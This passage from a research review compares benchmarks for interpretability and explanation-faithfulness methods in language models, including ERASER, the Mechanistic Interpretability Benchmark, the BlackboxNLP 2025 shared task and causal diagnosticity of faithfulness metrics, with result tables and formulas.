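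Overall, gradient-based methods did best across tasks and architectures. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis that includes the study, repeats this as its main finding. That result differs from the averages that DeYoung and colleagues published for ERASER, in which LIME beat gradients on both removal scores for film reviews and entailment, two of the three kinds of text that Atanasova and colleagues tested. Both results can be right, because DeYoung and colleagues' scores covered only the effects of removing words from one type of classifier, while Atanasova and colleagues drew their conclusion from five properties and three architectures. The two studies still support different choices of method. Neither settles which method is best for today's decoders, since gradient length was close to random in the agreement tests on Llama 3.

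### Toolkits

Several software packages let researchers run such tests without writing their own code. ferret applies several attribution methods to a transformer classifier and reports ERASER's removal scores, agreement with leave-one-out and overlap with human rationales. EvalxNLP (2025) runs similar tests on more methods and also scores how complex an explanation is. Inseq is for models that generate text, and mainly produces attributions rather than ranking them.

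These packages make it more likely that two teams calculate a score the same way, but they don't correct the score's faults. A comprehensiveness of 0.4 from a well-tested library can still come mostly from the damage that removing words does to the text.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the components inside a model that produce a behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for doing this. It fixes the tasks, the models and the altered inputs for every test case. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks include two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John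 went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

The benchmark has two tracks. In the first, a method has to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is enough to perform the task. To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues run the model on the original sentence but give everything outside the circuit the values it would have for an altered sentence, in which the answer is "John". They then calculate

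$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with every component replaced. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" by 3 points, the fully replaced model prefers "John" by 3, and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 1.5. Then $f$ is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75.

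Researchers had used such scores for two purposes, to find components that help with the task and to find everything that affects it, including components that do harm. Mueller and colleagues therefore defined two scores, both calculated over circuits of many sizes:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of the model's connections in the circuit. A high CPR means that the circuits perform the task well, and a CMD near 0 means that they behave like the full model. If $f$ is 0.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is 1.0, the same as for a perfect copy of the model, but CMD is 0.5.

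These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Llama 3.1 | Easy science, Llama 3.1 | Hard science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, single connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
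| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each component or connection. The version with integrated gradients performed best on average over both scores. The information flow routes method makes no interventions and selects a connection if the vector leaving one component closely resembles the vector entering the next. It did worse than random circuits in three of eleven combinations of model and task. This fits the research on grammar, where observing a link between two parts of a model was weak evidence that the model used it.

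The scores give most weight to large circuits. Because $k$ runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with up to a tenth of the connections, the ones a person might be able to understand, get only a tenth of the weight.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the methods against it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81. The method that replaces each connection in turn and measures the exact effect scored only 0.28. The researchers used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and the effects of single replacements may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

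### Locating a single variable

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular quantity. Researchers first write down an algorithm the model might be using. For 17 + 25, it might add 7 and 5, carry a 1, and then add the tens. They then take the supposed "carry" part of the model's vectors from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and copy it into the run on 17 + 25. If they have found the right part, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

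These are the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers:

| What the researcher swaps | Position of the right option (%) | Continent of a city (%) | Carry in addition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected single entries of the vector | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole vector | 46 | 53 | 35 |

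Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the plain entries of the vector, although researchers train these autoencoders to find more meaningful units. Mueller and colleagues point out that in another benchmark, AxBench, sparse autoencoders also did poorly against simple methods for steering a model.

DAS did best on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, as expected, since it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the algorithm under test. In CausalGym, however, a linear probe beat DAS once Arora and colleagues subtracted a control score for arbitrary answers. Mueller and colleagues make no such subtraction, so the two benchmarks can rank the same method differently without either being wrong.

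A low score is also ambiguous. In Gemma, no method found the carry more often than chance, which may be because the methods missed it or because Gemma adds numbers without a carry. This track also excludes every case the model got wrong, so its scores don't measure how well a method explains mistakes.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for locating variables. The workshop as a whole received 99 submissions (BlackboxNLP, 2025), so most researchers in the field did not take part in the competition.

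Participants could test their methods on public data, but the final scores came from a private test set with names that were not in the public data. The organisers judged entries on novelty as well as effectiveness.

One team combined the scores of four existing methods and got the strongest CPR results. Another kept only connections whose estimated effect had a consistent sign across samples of the training data, and did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best, because the ranking depends on the score. On the names task in GPT-2, the combined method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. No single set of circuits could get both scores, since an average $f$ of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. The method must therefore select different circuits for each score, so a researcher has to decide what the circuit is for before looking for it.

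Results also varied between models. A third team's method, which traces complete paths from input to output, had a CMD of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen, where random circuits scored 0.72.

The new entries for locating variables passed the model's vectors through non-linear functions. In Llama 3.1, one raised the score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, but it did not improve on DAS for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions could find any feature, even one the model does not contain, and they call for more controls. Large probes had the same problem.

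The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. For 2026, BlackboxNLP announced a reproducibility challenge, in which participants recheck published results instead of competing for the highest score. They can strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which matter, try other models and languages, or add new measures. The organisers welcomed negative results. One of their reasons was that probes, attribution methods and sparse autoencoders can all give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

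### Testing the tests

A benchmark is only as good as its scores, so researchers also need a way to validate those. One approach is diagnosticity, a measure that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It is the share of cases in which a metric gives a faithful explanation a higher score than an unfaithful one:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(u,v) \in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[F(u) > F(v)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the metric, $Z$ is a set of pairs in which $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chan and colleagues used random word scores as the unfaithful explanations. This method doesn't work for explanations written as sentences, because random text isn't an explanation.

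Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solved this by changing the model's beliefs. Suppose one copy of a model is changed to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. They call this causal diagnosticity. They changed the beliefs mainly by stating the new fact in the prompt. In the main experiments, they wrote the explanations themselves.

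They tested seven metrics for written explanations. Four of these alter the reasoning that a model writes before its answer:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning short.
- Filler tokens replace it with dots.
- Adding mistakes inserts errors and lets the model continue.
- Paraphrasing rewords it, which should leave the answer unchanged.

A fifth, CC-SHAP, checks whether the input words that mattered for the answer also mattered for the explanation. The table gives the diagnosticity of these five for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

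| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Analogies, Qwen | Analogies, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
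| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Paraphrasing is the only metric that scores above 0.5 in every column, and the difference is statistically significant in five of the eight. No metric did significantly better than guessing on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Filler tokens scored 0.82 on facts in Qwen but 0.28 in Gemma, so in Gemma the metric usually gave the wrong explanation a better score. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that unfamiliar text affects some of these metrics, as it does deletion tests.

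The remaining two metrics score far lower because they rarely distinguish between two explanations, not because they rate the unfaithful one higher. One inserts a random word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. It scored 0.00 throughout. The other measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer, and it never exceeded 0.08. Both metrics give only a few possible scores, and the formula counts every tie as a failure. A metric that randomly called each explanation faithful or unfaithful would therefore score 0.25, not 0.5. When Zaman and Srivastava turned filler tokens into a yes/no metric, its result on facts in Qwen fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

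The labels that mark explanations as faithful or unfaithful may also be unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on the fact task, but less than half the time on the analogy task. CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 in Gemma comes from the analogy task, so it may not be a success. Changing the model's weights instead of the prompt lowered the scores, but gave similar results across metrics, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 for each task.

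None of this directly tests comprehensiveness or other scores for heat maps. The closest equivalents for those scores come from Zheng and colleagues, who added known amounts of noise to good explanations, and from Zhao and Aletras, who compared attributions with random numbers.

### One standard or several?

The case for a common standard is strongest where researchers choose their own tests. Lyu and colleagues found that papers on faithfulness typically use a single evaluation method, and that results from different papers are often incompatible. Teams that have to report the same metrics on the same data can't choose the test on which their method looks best. Fixed inputs also matter because, in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the altered sentence largely defines the task. Two teams that altered sentences differently would be looking for different circuits.

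One argument against a single score is that people need explanations for different purposes. Lyu and colleagues note that developers, other researchers and end users may want entirely different kinds. A translator, for example, may care less about faithfulness than a developer looking for a hidden shortcut. Mueller and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem and ended up with two scores for circuits.

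Researchers may also optimise their methods for a fixed score. Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same tasks repeatedly can produce methods that improve only on those tasks, so two of their four main tasks were ones the field had barely studied. The thesis containing Atanasova and colleagues' study goes further by using three of the diagnostic properties, including faithfulness, as extra training signals. Madsen and colleagues also train their language model for interpretability, and report that it improves with scale on the interpretability measures they define.

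Training for faithfulness is sensible, but a measure used in training is no longer an independent check. For example, even random words scored higher on comprehensiveness when classifiers were built to detect altered text. A model trained to be interpretable should therefore be tested on measures its developers did not optimise for, in line with Jacovi and Goldberg's fourth guideline.

On balance, the evidence supports using shared data, shared baselines and private test sets rather than a single ranking. Existing frameworks give conflicting results for LIME, gradients and DAS, and averaging their scores would hide the reasons.

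### Which frameworks still test language?

El Zini and Awad wanted each task to name an aspect of syntax or semantics. Few of the later frameworks do:

| Framework | Named aspect of language | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER | None | Marked text, and the effect of removing words |
| Atanasova and colleagues | None | Marked text, masking, confidence and consistency |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | Who receives an object; a city's country, continent and language | Effect of swapping internal values |
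| CausalGym | 29 tasks, such as subject–verb agreement | Effect of swapping internal values |
| Causal diagnosticity | None, though its tasks use facts about the world | Known edits to the model's beliefs |

CausalGym is the closest to the proposal for syntax, and the tasks about cities are the closest for semantics. In both, researchers construct pairs of inputs that differ in the relevant aspect and measure how the model responds, whereas the proposal needs people to mark the words that ought to matter.

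These benchmarks test internal components and directions, not heat maps. To test whether an attribution method can find the subject of a verb, researchers still have to use a dataset from an individual paper, such as the 29,000 sentences from Arras and colleagues.
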